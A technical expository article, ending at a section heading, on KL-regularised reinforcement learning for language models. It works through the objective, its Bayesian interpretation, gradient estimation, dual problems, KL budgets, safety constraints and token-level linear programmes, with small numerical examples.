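# KL-regularised reinforcement learning for aligning language models: the dual problem and the difficulty of estimating its gradients

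## What does KL-regularised training ask a language model to do?

KL-regularised reinforcement learning fine-tunes a language model to raise the average reward of its responses, with a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, that keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself. Developers use it to make models follow instructions, avoid offensive text and solve mathematics problems. This optimisation problem has a dual, a companion problem in which the unknown is a value function instead of the model's parameters. Both problems contain averages over every response the model could write. Training software has to estimate these averages from a few samples, which causes most of the difficulty.

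*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training loop with three steps. The model samples responses to a prompt, a reward function assigns each response a number, and an optimiser adjusts the parameters to make higher-reward responses more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the number comes from a reward model, a network that developers train on human comparisons between responses. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from a program that checks the answer.

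Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for a complete response and $\pi(y|x)$ for the probability that the model gives that response. Reinforcement learning calls $\pi$ the policy. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. For each prompt the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

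and training maximises its average over a set of prompts. The weight $\beta$ is an exchange rate: a policy may move one more unit of KL away from the reference model only if its mean reward rises by at least $\beta$. Clay and colleagues divide the reward by a constant and leave the penalty unweighted, which is the same problem in other units.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) traces the objective to work on optimal control in the 2000s and its use in language models to 2019 onwards. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the KL penalty as the most popular regulariser in RLHF as of 2026. Practice in RLVR is more divided. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, states the same objective but sets $\beta = 0$, following other recent work.

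To illustrate this trade-off, suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and $\beta = 0.2$. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and their rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, so the least likely response has the highest reward.

| Policy (A, B, C) | Mean reward | KL(π‖π_ref) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) | 0.055 | 0 | 0.055 |
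| Always C (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 4.61 | 0.079 |
| A mixture (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.217 |

Always answering C earns eighteen times the reference model's reward, but the KL penalty cancels nearly all of that reward. The mixture earns about a third as much reward as always answering C, but its reward minus the penalty is much higher.

### KL divergence and its chain rule

The KL divergence is the average, under its first argument, of a log-ratio:

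$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. It is also asymmetric. For the mixture in the table, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is 0.67, while $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$ is 0.39. The policy gives C a probability of 0.20, twenty times the reference model's figure, which contributes 0.60 of the 0.67. With the arguments swapped, C has a weight of only 0.01, and the divergence comes almost entirely from A's lower probability under the policy. The gap is wider still for the policy that always answers C, where $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$ is infinite because the policy gives zero probability to responses that the reference model produces. The objective uses $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so the penalty stays finite when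 a policy drops responses but is heavy when it favours text that is improbable under the reference model.

The usual names for the two directions of the KL divergence are ambiguous. Lambert calls $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$ the reverse KL, whereas Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, give that name to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$. Writing out both arguments avoids the ambiguity.

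A language model produces a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of the response is a product of next-token probabilities and its log-ratio is a sum:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} = \sum_t \log\frac{\pi(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})}.$$

Now average over responses drawn from $\pi$. At each position, hold the prefix $y_{<t}$ fixed and average over the next token first. That inner average is, by definition, the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions, which gives the chain rule:

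$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x,y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

Each next-token KL is a sum over the vocabulary, which a computer can calculate exactly. The outer average is harder because it runs over all the prefixes the policy might write. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that the set of strings is infinite, so we can't expect to compute this average exactly for neural language models. The common implementation, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, uses only the sampled tokens. It subtracts $\beta$ times the log-ratio at each one and adds the reward at the end of the response. The prefixes also come from $\pi$, so changing an early token changes which later terms enter the sum.

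### Why the penalty is there

With $\beta$ set to zero, the best policy in the example always answers C. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that without the KL penalty, whenever one response has the highest reward, the optimal policy puts all its probability on that response. They stress that the problem would remain even with perfect exploration and a reward that captured human preferences exactly.

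The argument is more complicated when several responses share the top reward, because every distribution over them is then optimal, from a single repeated answer to the full variety. The forum version of the paper, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, shows samples from a model whose reward was 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 otherwise. Infinitely many texts qualify, yet the trained model mentioned Paris over and over. Dymetman's analysis shows that the objective did not require this. Adding a KL penalty breaks the tie. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches the reference model conditioned on giving a top-reward response, which preserves the relative probabilities of those responses.

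The penalty also guards against errors in the reward. A reward model is most likely to be reliable near its training text. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, the penalty keeps the policy near that region, where language quality is also known to be reasonable. Lambert lists what happens when optimisation goes beyond it: repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematics that is easy to follow but extremely wrong. However, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that the penalty limits how much the policy changes but not in which direction. If the reference model already exploits a flaw in the checker fairly often, keeping the policy close to it guarantees little.

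It is hard to tell from the value of $\beta$ alone how much protection it gives. Dymetman calculates that, when a checker marks responses right or wrong, an optimal policy that is right 90% of the time requires $\beta$ to be 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it is right half the time. A positive $\beta$ also does not rule out collapse. Dymetman trained a toy model on three-token sequences, which counted as correct if their first and last tokens matched. The model could see only the previous token, so it could not represent the ideal distribution over the nine correct sequences. After training, it put 97% of its probability on three of them at $\beta = 0.2$, and on only one at $\beta = 0.1$.

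GX-Chen et al. (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, go further and trace the problem to the objective. They show that with a small $\beta$ and equal rewards for all correct answers, the optimum itself tends to be concentrated, whichever algorithm is used. This fits with Dymetman's tie-breaking result, since an optimum that preserves the reference model's proportions among correct answers is only as varied as the reference model was. In trained models, the penalty seems to slow the loss of variety without stopping it. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports this effect with $\beta = 0.005$ in runs that rewarded models for their own certainty, a signal that encourages collapse.

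### The penalised objective as Bayesian inference

Korbak and colleagues offer a different account of what the penalty does. Lower all rewards by a constant so that none is positive, which changes no comparison between policies. Then $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ lies between 0 and 1, and one can treat it as the probability that response $y$ passes some test. Take the reference model as the prior over responses. Bayes' rule gives the distribution of responses that pass:

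$$p(y\,|\,\text{pass}) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the chance that a response from the reference model passes. In the example, lowering the rewards by 1 gives pass probabilities of about 0.007 for A, 0.08 for B and 1 for C. C is 148 times as likely to pass as A and 90 times as rare, so the posterior favours it by about 1.6 to 1.

The link to training is a standard inequality. Because the logarithm is concave, any policy $\pi$ satisfies

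$$\log Z(x) = \log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\pi(y|x)}\right] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\beta}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{J(\pi)}{\beta}.$$

The gap between the two sides is the KL divergence from the policy to the posterior. Maximising $J$ therefore moves the policy towards the posterior, which statisticians call variational inference. A policy that matched the posterior exactly would be optimal. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof and notes that the result was already known from earlier work on control as inference.

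People disagree about whether the posterior is a desirable target. In comments on the forum version, one person argued that a model should usually give its single best answer, that closeness to web text is "more of a hack", and that a developer who wants variety should put it in the reward. Another replied that if people can never give good feedback on hard questions, staying near existing data is an important defence against optimising bad feedback. The reply seems right for learned rewards and weaker where a program can check the answer, and practice has split over setting $\beta$ to zero along roughly the same line. Korbak and colleagues also concede that their view gives little help in choosing settings such as $\beta$. The dual problem needs only the inequality, which holds whether or not the posterior is a desirable target.

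### The gradient and its estimate from samples

Training moves the parameters $\theta$ of the policy along the gradient of the objective. For a fixed reward, meaning one that does not itself depend on $\theta$, the gradient takes three lines:

$$\begin{aligned}\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] &= \sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\,\pi(y|x)\\ &= \sum_y \pi(y|x)\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y|x)\\ &= \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y|x)\big].\end{aligned}$$

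The middle step uses $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$. The vector $\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y|x)$ is called the score, and its average under $\pi$ is zero because probabilities sum to one. The derivation doesn't differentiate the reward, so the reward can come from a checker that only outputs yes or no.

The last line is an average over responses, so we can estimate it by averaging $r\,\nabla\log\pi$ over $n$ responses drawn from the policy. In *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019) judge such estimates mainly by their bias, their variance and the computation they require. An estimate is unbiased if its average over many repetitions equals the true value, and the usual guarantees that training converges rely on this property. Variance measures the scatter between repetitions, and low variance permits larger training steps.

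Suppose each response in the example has its own adjustable logit (the number that a softmax turns into a probability), and training starts from the reference model. The true derivative of the mean reward with respect to C's logit is 0.00945. An estimate from a single draw is zero if the draw is A, which happens nine times in ten, −0.005 if it is B, and 0.99 if it is C, which happens once in a hundred draws. The estimate's expected value is 0.00945, so it is unbiased, but its standard deviation is about 0.099, about ten times the true derivative. Averaging roughly 110 draws reduces the standard deviation to the size of the derivative. A batch of eight draws contains no C 92% of the time.

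Clay and colleagues saw the same thing in real models, which they rewarded only for producing a particular film quotation. A model that already produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time made no progress for about 40 steps, then learned to produce it. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned to.

Estimates of the penalty also vary from sample to sample. For the mixture (0.50, 0.30, 0.20), the log-ratio is −0.59 on A, 1.20 on B and 3.00 on C. Its average is the correct 0.67, but half of all single draws give a negative estimate, even though the KL divergence cannot be negative. Averaging $n$ draws reduces the variance slowly, in proportion to $1/n$, as Amini and colleagues show, and may not remove bias at all. The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias, so accepting a little bias to reduce variance can be worthwhile when there are few samples.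 In a test with 100 possible responses, Tang and Munos found that a biased KL estimate was more accurate than the plain log-ratio at small sample sizes and less accurate at large ones.

All of these methods use the stop-gradient operator $\mathrm{sg}$, which returns the value of its argument but makes deep-learning software treat that value as a constant when differentiating. To obtain the gradient above, programmers have the software differentiate $\mathrm{sg}(r(x,y))\,\log\pi(y|x)$, which gives $r\,\nabla\log\pi$. The value of the expression itself has no particular meaning. The operator is redundant for a fixed reward, but it matters once the penalty is folded into the reward, as $r(x,y) - \beta\log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x))$, because this penalised reward contains the policy and therefore depends on $\theta$. *Advantage Matching* (2026) derives the gradient of the KL term separately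 for that reason. Omitting the stop-gradient from the penalised reward adds a term to the derivative.

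## What is the dual when a response is one action?

Gradient training improves a policy in small, noisy steps, but in theory we can solve for the best policy directly if we treat the complete response as a single action. For a given prompt, a policy then assigns a probability to each response. If these probabilities can take any non-negative values that sum to one, there is a formula for the best policy and another for its value.

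### The target policy and its value

Fix a prompt. To maximise $J(\pi)$ subject to $\sum_y \pi(y|x) = 1$, introduce a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which acts as a price on breaking the constraint. Add $\lambda\,(1 - \sum_y \pi(y|x))$ to the objective, maximise as if there were no constraint, and then pick the $\lambda$ for which the constraint holds. Setting the derivative with respect to each probability to zero gives

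$$\log\pi(y|x) = \frac{r(x,y) - \lambda}{\beta} - 1 + \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x),$$

so $\pi(y|x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,e^{-1-\lambda/\beta}$. The last factor is the same for every response, and the probabilities sum to one only if it equals $1/Z(x)$. Hence

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big].$$

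The objective is strictly concave in the probabilities, so it has no other maximum. This target policy $\pi^*$ is the Bayesian posterior of the previous section. Shifting the rewards there multiplied the numerator and $Z(x)$ by the same factor, so the posterior did not change.

*From Approximation to Emergence* notes that, under this formula, a response to which the reference model gives zero probability keeps zero probability, however high its reward. A softmax never outputs an exact zero, but a very small reference probability has a similar effect in practice. A response with a reference probability of $10^{-30}$ needs a reward advantage of about $69\beta$ to become as likely as one that the reference model nearly always gives.

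To find the value of the optimum, substitute $\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) = r/\beta - \log Z$ into the objective. The rewards cancel, leaving

$$V^*(x) = J(\pi^*) = \beta\log Z(x) = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big].$$

In the running example, with $\beta = 0.2$, the factors $e^{r/\beta}$ for A, B and C are 1, 12.18 and 148.4. Multiplying by the reference probabilities gives 0.900, 1.096 and 1.484, which add up to $Z \approx 3.481$. Dividing by $Z$ gives $\pi^* \approx (0.259, 0.315, 0.426)$, and $V^* = 0.2 \times \log 3.481 \approx 0.249$. Computing the objective directly gives the same value. The mean reward is 0.584 and the KL from the reference model is 1.672, so the objective is $0.584 - 0.2\times 1.672 \approx 0.249$.

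In probability theory, the equation $\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{r/\beta}] = \max_\pi J(\pi)$ is known as the Donsker–Varadhan variational formula. It expresses the maximum over all policies in terms of an average under the fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

The multiplier itself also has a meaning. Matching the two expressions for the common factor gives $\lambda = V^*(x) - \beta$, so the price of the normalisation constraint is the optimal value, up to a constant. Write $v = \lambda + \beta$ and carry out the unconstrained maximisation for an arbitrary $v$. The result is the dual function

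$$g(v) = v + \beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{(r(x,y)-v)/\beta}\big] - 1\Big).$$

Every $v$ gives an upper bound on $V^*(x)$, and the bound is tight only at $v = V^*(x)$. In the example, $v = 0.2$ gives 0.256 and $v = 0.3$ gives 0.255, both slightly above $V^*(x) \approx 0.249$. The unknown is now one number per prompt. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) derives this minimisation for a family of penalties called f-divergences. For the KL divergence, solving it by hand gives the log-partition function.

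### Maximising reward as matching a distribution

The target policy also makes it possible to score every other policy. Rearranging its formula gives $r = V^* + \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Put this into the objective of any policy $\pi$, and the reference model drops out:

$$J(\pi) = V^*(x) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi^*(y|x) - \log\pi(y|x)\big] = V^*(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*).$$

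*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) states the identity for a penalty that keeps the policy close to whichever model generated the training data, but the algebra is the same. The identity gives the exact gap in the earlier inequality. Since $V^*(x)$ does not depend on the policy, the gradient of $J(\pi)$ is $-\beta$ times the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$.

The identity accounts for every row of the earlier table. The mixture (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) has a KL divergence of 0.164 from the target policy, which lowers its objective by 0.033, to 0.217. The policy that always answers C has a divergence of 0.852, which lowers its objective by 0.170. The reference model has the largest divergence, 0.972, which lowers its objective by 0.194.

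Training a model to imitate samples from $\pi^*$ would minimise $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi)$ instead. Both objectives have $\pi^*$ as their optimum if the model can represent it. Otherwise, their optima can differ because the KL divergence is asymmetric. Imitation mainly penalises the model for missing responses that $\pi^*$ makes likely, while maximising $J$ mainly penalises it for producing responses that $\pi^*$ makes rare.

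Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, use the same algebra to show that near-optimal policies must resemble each other. If a policy $\pi$ is no further from the reference model than $\pi^*$ is, and its mean reward is $\delta$ lower than that of $\pi^*$, then $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$ is at most $\delta/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.2$, a shortfall of 0.01 allows a divergence of at most 0.05. The bound holds however the policy was produced, with or without training. Yang and colleagues apply it to best-of-$N$ sampling, which draws $N$ responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward. They prove that best-of-$N$ approaches $\pi^*$ as responses get longer, but only for a simplified model that picks each token independently and a reward that adds up over tokens.

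### Large and small β

The target policy changes a great deal with the weight of the penalty, as the example shows.

| β | π* (A, B, C) | Mean reward | KL(π*‖π_ref) | V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.895, 0.094, 0.011) | 0.058 | 0.0002 | 0.057 |
| 1 | (0.837, 0.138, 0.025) | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.073 |
| 0.2 | (0.259, 0.315, 0.426) | 0.584 | 1.672 | 0.249 |
| 0.1 | (0.004, 0.057, 0.939) | 0.968 | 4.219 | 0.546 |
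| 0.05 | (0.000, 0.000, 1.000) | 1.000 | 4.601 | 0.770 |

When $\beta$ is large, every factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to 1, so the target policy approaches the reference model and $V^*$ approaches that model's mean reward, 0.055. When $\beta$ is small, the largest factor dominates the others, and $V^*$ approaches $1 - \beta\log(1/0.01)$. This is the top reward minus the KL penalty for always giving a response that the reference model gives 1% of the time. $V^*$ therefore lies between the mean and the maximum reward, and is closer to the mean when $\beta$ is larger.

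Most of the change in $\pi^*$ happens over a narrow range of $\beta$. Halving $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.1 raises C's share from 43% to 94%, while lowering $\beta$ from 10 to 1 hardly changes it. The range depends on the units of the reward, because doubling every reward has the same effect on $\pi^*$ as halving $\beta$.

### From a fixed penalty to a KL budget

One way to avoid guessing $\beta$ is to set a limit on the divergence directly. Lambert notes that much research on RLHF asks how best to spend a "KL budget". With a budget $\varepsilon$, the problem is to maximise $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]$ subject to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \varepsilon$. Give the constraint a multiplier $\eta > 0$, and the Lagrangian is

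$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \eta\varepsilon.$$

For a fixed $\eta$ this is the original objective with $\eta$ in place of $\beta$, plus a constant. Its maximum over policies is already known, which leaves a problem in one variable:

$$\min_{\eta>0}\;\; \eta\varepsilon + \eta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\eta}\big].$$

The function is convex, and its derivative is $\varepsilon - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\eta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi_\eta$ is the target policy for penalty weight $\eta$. At the minimum, the KL divergence therefore equals the budget $\varepsilon$. The weight $\beta$ in the penalised problem is the multiplier of an implicit KL budget. In the example, choosing $\beta = 0.2$ is equivalent to choosing a budget of 1.672.

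With a KL budget of 0.5, the best $\eta$ is about 0.308 and the highest mean reward is 0.301. Any other $\eta$ also gives a valid upper bound on the mean reward. At $\eta = 0.2$, the dual function equals $0.1 + 0.249 = 0.349$, so no policy within the budget can have a mean reward above 0.349. The mixture (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) is the target policy for $\eta \approx 0.279$, so no policy with a KL of 0.67 or less has a higher mean reward. It scores lower than $\pi^*$ at $\beta = 0.2$ only because it stays closer to the reference policy. Once the budget exceeds 4.61, the KL of always answering C, the constraint no longer binds and the best $\eta$ goes to zero.

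The same dual appears in distributionally robust optimisation, a branch of operations research that plans for the worst distribution near an estimated one. Finding the largest expected loss within a given KL distance is the same problem with the loss as the reward. For small budgets, a formula in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) implies that $\eta$ is approximately the standard deviation of the reward under the reference model divided by $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$. The mean reward then rises by approximately that standard deviation times $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, so doubling the gain takes four times the KL. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) shows that this formula for $\eta$ is exact at every budget when the loss is linear and the data are normally distributed. The rewards in the example are far from normal, and the approximation is less accurate at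 the larger budget. It predicts a mean reward of 0.079 at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, where the true value is 0.081, and 0.227 at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, where the true value is 0.301.

A practical advantage of a budget over a penalty is that rescaling the reward doesn't change the policy, because $\eta$ rescales with it. With a budget, the developer must also choose explicitly whether to limit the KL for each prompt or on average. Yang and colleagues limit it for each prompt, which gives every prompt its own multiplier. A single $\beta$ corresponds to a limit on the average, and lets the policy use more KL on prompts where doing so raises the reward more.

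### Adding a safety constraint

Developers can impose other requirements in the same way. Suppose a second model scores the safety of each response, and the average score must reach a threshold. In the example, suppose A and B score 1, C scores 0, and the required average is 0.8. The target policy answers C too often and averages only 0.574. To enforce the constraint, we add $\lambda$ times the surplus (the safety score minus 0.8) to the reward, where $\lambda \ge 0$ is a multiplier. For each $\lambda$, the best policy is again the reference model reweighted by an exponential, now of the combined reward. The average safety score is exactly 0.8 at $\lambda \approx 0.218$, where the policy is (0.361, 0.439, 0.200) and the objective is 0.226, down from 0.249. The multiplier is the rate at which the objective falls as the threshold rises, so raising the threshold by 0.01 would lower the objective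 by about 0.002. The constraint applies only to the average, so this policy still gives the unsafe response a fifth of the time.

Huang and colleagues use the closed form to find the multipliers before training starts. With the reward $r$ and a vector $h$ of safety surpluses, the dual function is

$$D(\lambda) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\exp\Big(\frac{r(x,y) + \lambda\cdot h(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)\Big]\Big].$$

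The dual function $D$ is convex and has one variable per constraint, so usually one or a few. Its gradient is the average surplus under the reweighted policy, which can be estimated by scoring responses from the reference model once and reweighting them for each new $\lambda$. If some policy strictly satisfies every constraint, the minimum of $D$ equals the best constrained objective. The method then trains the language model once, on the combined reward with $\lambda$ fixed. The same scores can be reused for other thresholds and other values of $\beta$.

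They tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter model with one safety constraint. They drew 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, solved the dual for eight thresholds and fine-tuned the model with the resulting multipliers. The dual predicted the trained models' safety gains well, and the models came close to satisfying the constraints. They used the same safety model for training and evaluation, so the agreement is stronger evidence for the duality calculation than for the safety of the responses. In a separate comparison judged by GPT-4 Turbo, the method gave the best safety of the methods they tried at any given level of helpfulness.

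The number of responses per prompt mattered more than the number of prompts. The estimated multiplier stabilised with about 600 prompts, but it was too large with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, especially for strict thresholds. A likely cause is that the logarithm of a sample average is a biased estimate of $\log Z$.

### Updating the policy and the multiplier together

Earlier work adjusted the multiplier during training. Safe RLHF, the best-known method of this type, alternates between a few gradient steps on the policy and a step on $\lambda$, which rises while the model violates the constraint and falls when the model more than satisfies it. This can be unstable. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) illustrates why with the problem $\min_y\max_x xy$, whose solution is $x = y = 0$. With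 simultaneous gradient steps of size $\alpha$, the iterates circle the solution, and each step multiplies their distance from it by $\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the distance grows about 145-fold in 1,000 steps. Averaging the iterates can still give the right answer in problems of this kind, but developers deploy the last model.

The example shows that cycling can happen, but RLHF may not cycle, because the KL penalty adds curvature on the policy's side that this small problem lacks. Li and colleagues propose correcting each update with a prediction of the next gradient, which damps the rotation. They prove that the final policy then converges to the optimum if policies can be arbitrary distributions, and to a neighbourhood of it if they are neural networks. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty for violations. In the example, this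 would work for any penalty weight above 0.218 if the penalty applied to a shortfall in the average score.

### Models that cannot represent the optimum

The formulas so far assume that the policy can be any distribution. A neural network with finitely many parameters may be unable to match $\pi^*$, as with Dymetman's toy model in the previous section. By the identity above, the highest objective it can reach is then $V^*(x) - \beta\min_\theta \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi^*)$, so the dual value is higher than training can achieve.

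With a safety constraint, the closed-form dual can also give the wrong multiplier for a model. Suppose the model in the example has a single parameter $t$, which multiplies the reference odds of B against A by $e^t$ and those of C against A by $e^{2t}$. It can represent every target policy in the table of $\beta$ values. It can't represent the constrained optimum (0.361, 0.439, 0.200), because when C's probability is 0.200, B's can't be as high as 0.439. If we train the model with the multiplier from the closed-form dual, 0.218, its safety score is 0.74 instead of the required 0.8. The correct multiplier for this model is 0.332, which gives the familiar mixture (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) and an objective of 0.217.

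*Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* (2025) addresses this problem with an iterative dual method. The method trains the model for the current multiplier, measures how far the trained model is from satisfying the constraints, adjusts the multiplier and repeats. Because the measurements come from the trained model rather than an ideal distribution, the multiplier can move from 0.218 towards 0.332. The guarantees depend on a parametrisation gap $\nu$, which measures how closely the network can approximate an arbitrary policy. The gap between the ideal optimum and the dual value shrinks with $\nu$, while the bounds on the trained policy's errors scale with $\sqrt{\nu}$, which is larger than $\nu$ when $\nu$ is small. Similarly, in the example, the limited model loses only 0.010 of the objective, but the wrong multiplier causes it to miss the safety threshold by 0.06.

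*ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which trains models to turn questions into database queries, reaches the compatible result that the constrained problem and its dual have the same value if the parametrisation gap is zero, even though the problem is not convex in the network's parameters. The gap may be close to zero for large networks, but nobody can check this directly, because $\pi^*$ is a distribution over every possible response. The iterative method is therefore safer when a constraint matters, but Li and colleagues point out that it has to solve the policy problem almost completely for every update of the multiplier, whereas the one-shot method trains the model once.

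## What does the dual look like token by token?

The one-action dual gives a value for the prompt but not for each token choice. The value of choosing a token depends on what can follow it. Reinforcement learning describes such choices with a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a rule for moving between states, and rewards.

For text, the state $s$ is the prompt $x$ plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token $w$, and the next state is the longer prefix $sw$. In an example from *InverseRLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024), the state is "The color of the sky", and if the model picks "is", the next state is "The color of the sky is". Only the choice of token is random. An end-of-text token finishes the response. *Trust Region Policy Distillation* (2026) sends all finished responses to one common end state, while *InverseRLignment* leaves the finished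 text in place. Leaving the text in place makes the algebra easier, so we assume that every response has exactly $T$ tokens, with shorter ones padded with repeated end tokens. The reward usually arrives only with the last token, but the equations allow a reward $r(s,w)$ at every step.

A small example shows how the duals differ. The vocabulary has two tokens, a and b, and every response is two tokens long. The reference model picks each token with probability one half. The response aa has reward 1, the other three have reward 0, and $\beta = 0.5$.

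### Occupancy measures and the linear programme

The occupancy measure $d(s,w)$ of a policy is the probability that its response passes through the prefix $s$ and continues with $w$. A prefix can be reached only by generating its tokens in order, so Sun and van der Schaar write $d(s,w)$ as a product of next-token probabilities, with no sum over routes as there would be for a robot that can reach the same spot in many ways. The occupancies at the last position are the probabilities of complete responses. In the example, the reference model has an occupancy of 0.5 for each first token and 0.25 for each of the four continuations.

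The mean reward of a policy is $\sum_{s,w} d(s,w)\,r(s,w)$. This is linear in the occupancies, whereas in terms of next-token probabilities it contains products of up to $T$ unknowns. The price is a set of flow constraints, because not every table of numbers is the occupancy of some policy. Whatever probability flows into a prefix must flow out again through its next tokens:

$$\max_{d\ge 0}\ \sum_{s,w} d(s,w)\,r(s,w)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_w d(x,w)=1,\qquad \sum_{w'} d(sw,w') = d(s,w)\ \text{ for every unfinished } sw.$$

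To find the dual of this linear programme, give the constraint at each prefix a multiplier $V(s)$, set $V$ to zero for finished responses, and collect the terms that contain each occupancy. The Lagrangian becomes

$$V(x) + \sum_{s,w} d(s,w)\,A_V(s,w),\qquad A_V(s,w) = r(s,w) + V(sw) - V(s).$$

The quantity $A_V$ is called the advantage of the token: the reward it brings, plus the value of the prefix it leads to, minus the value of the current prefix. If any advantage were positive, the Lagrangian could grow without limit as $d(s,w)$ increased. The dual has to rule this out, which leaves

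$$\min_V\ V(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V(s)\ \ge\ r(s,w) + V(sw)\ \text{ for all } s, w.$$

The smallest values that satisfy the constraints are $V(s) = \max_w\,[r(s,w) + V(sw)]$, which is the Bellman equation for the best achievable reward. In the example, $V(\text{a}) = 1$, $V(\text{b}) = 0$ and $V(\text{start}) = 1$. Every token with a negative advantage has zero occupancy at the optimum, so the policy always generates aa.

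Textbooks usually call the problem over values the primal and the problem over occupancies the dual. *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Neu, Gómez and Jonsson, 2017) reverses the labels, as we do above, because its penalties are functions of the occupancies. A real language model has too many possible responses for us to solve either problem directly, but the linear programme is useful because we can add a penalty to it and see how the dual changes.

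### A penalty on the joint occupancy

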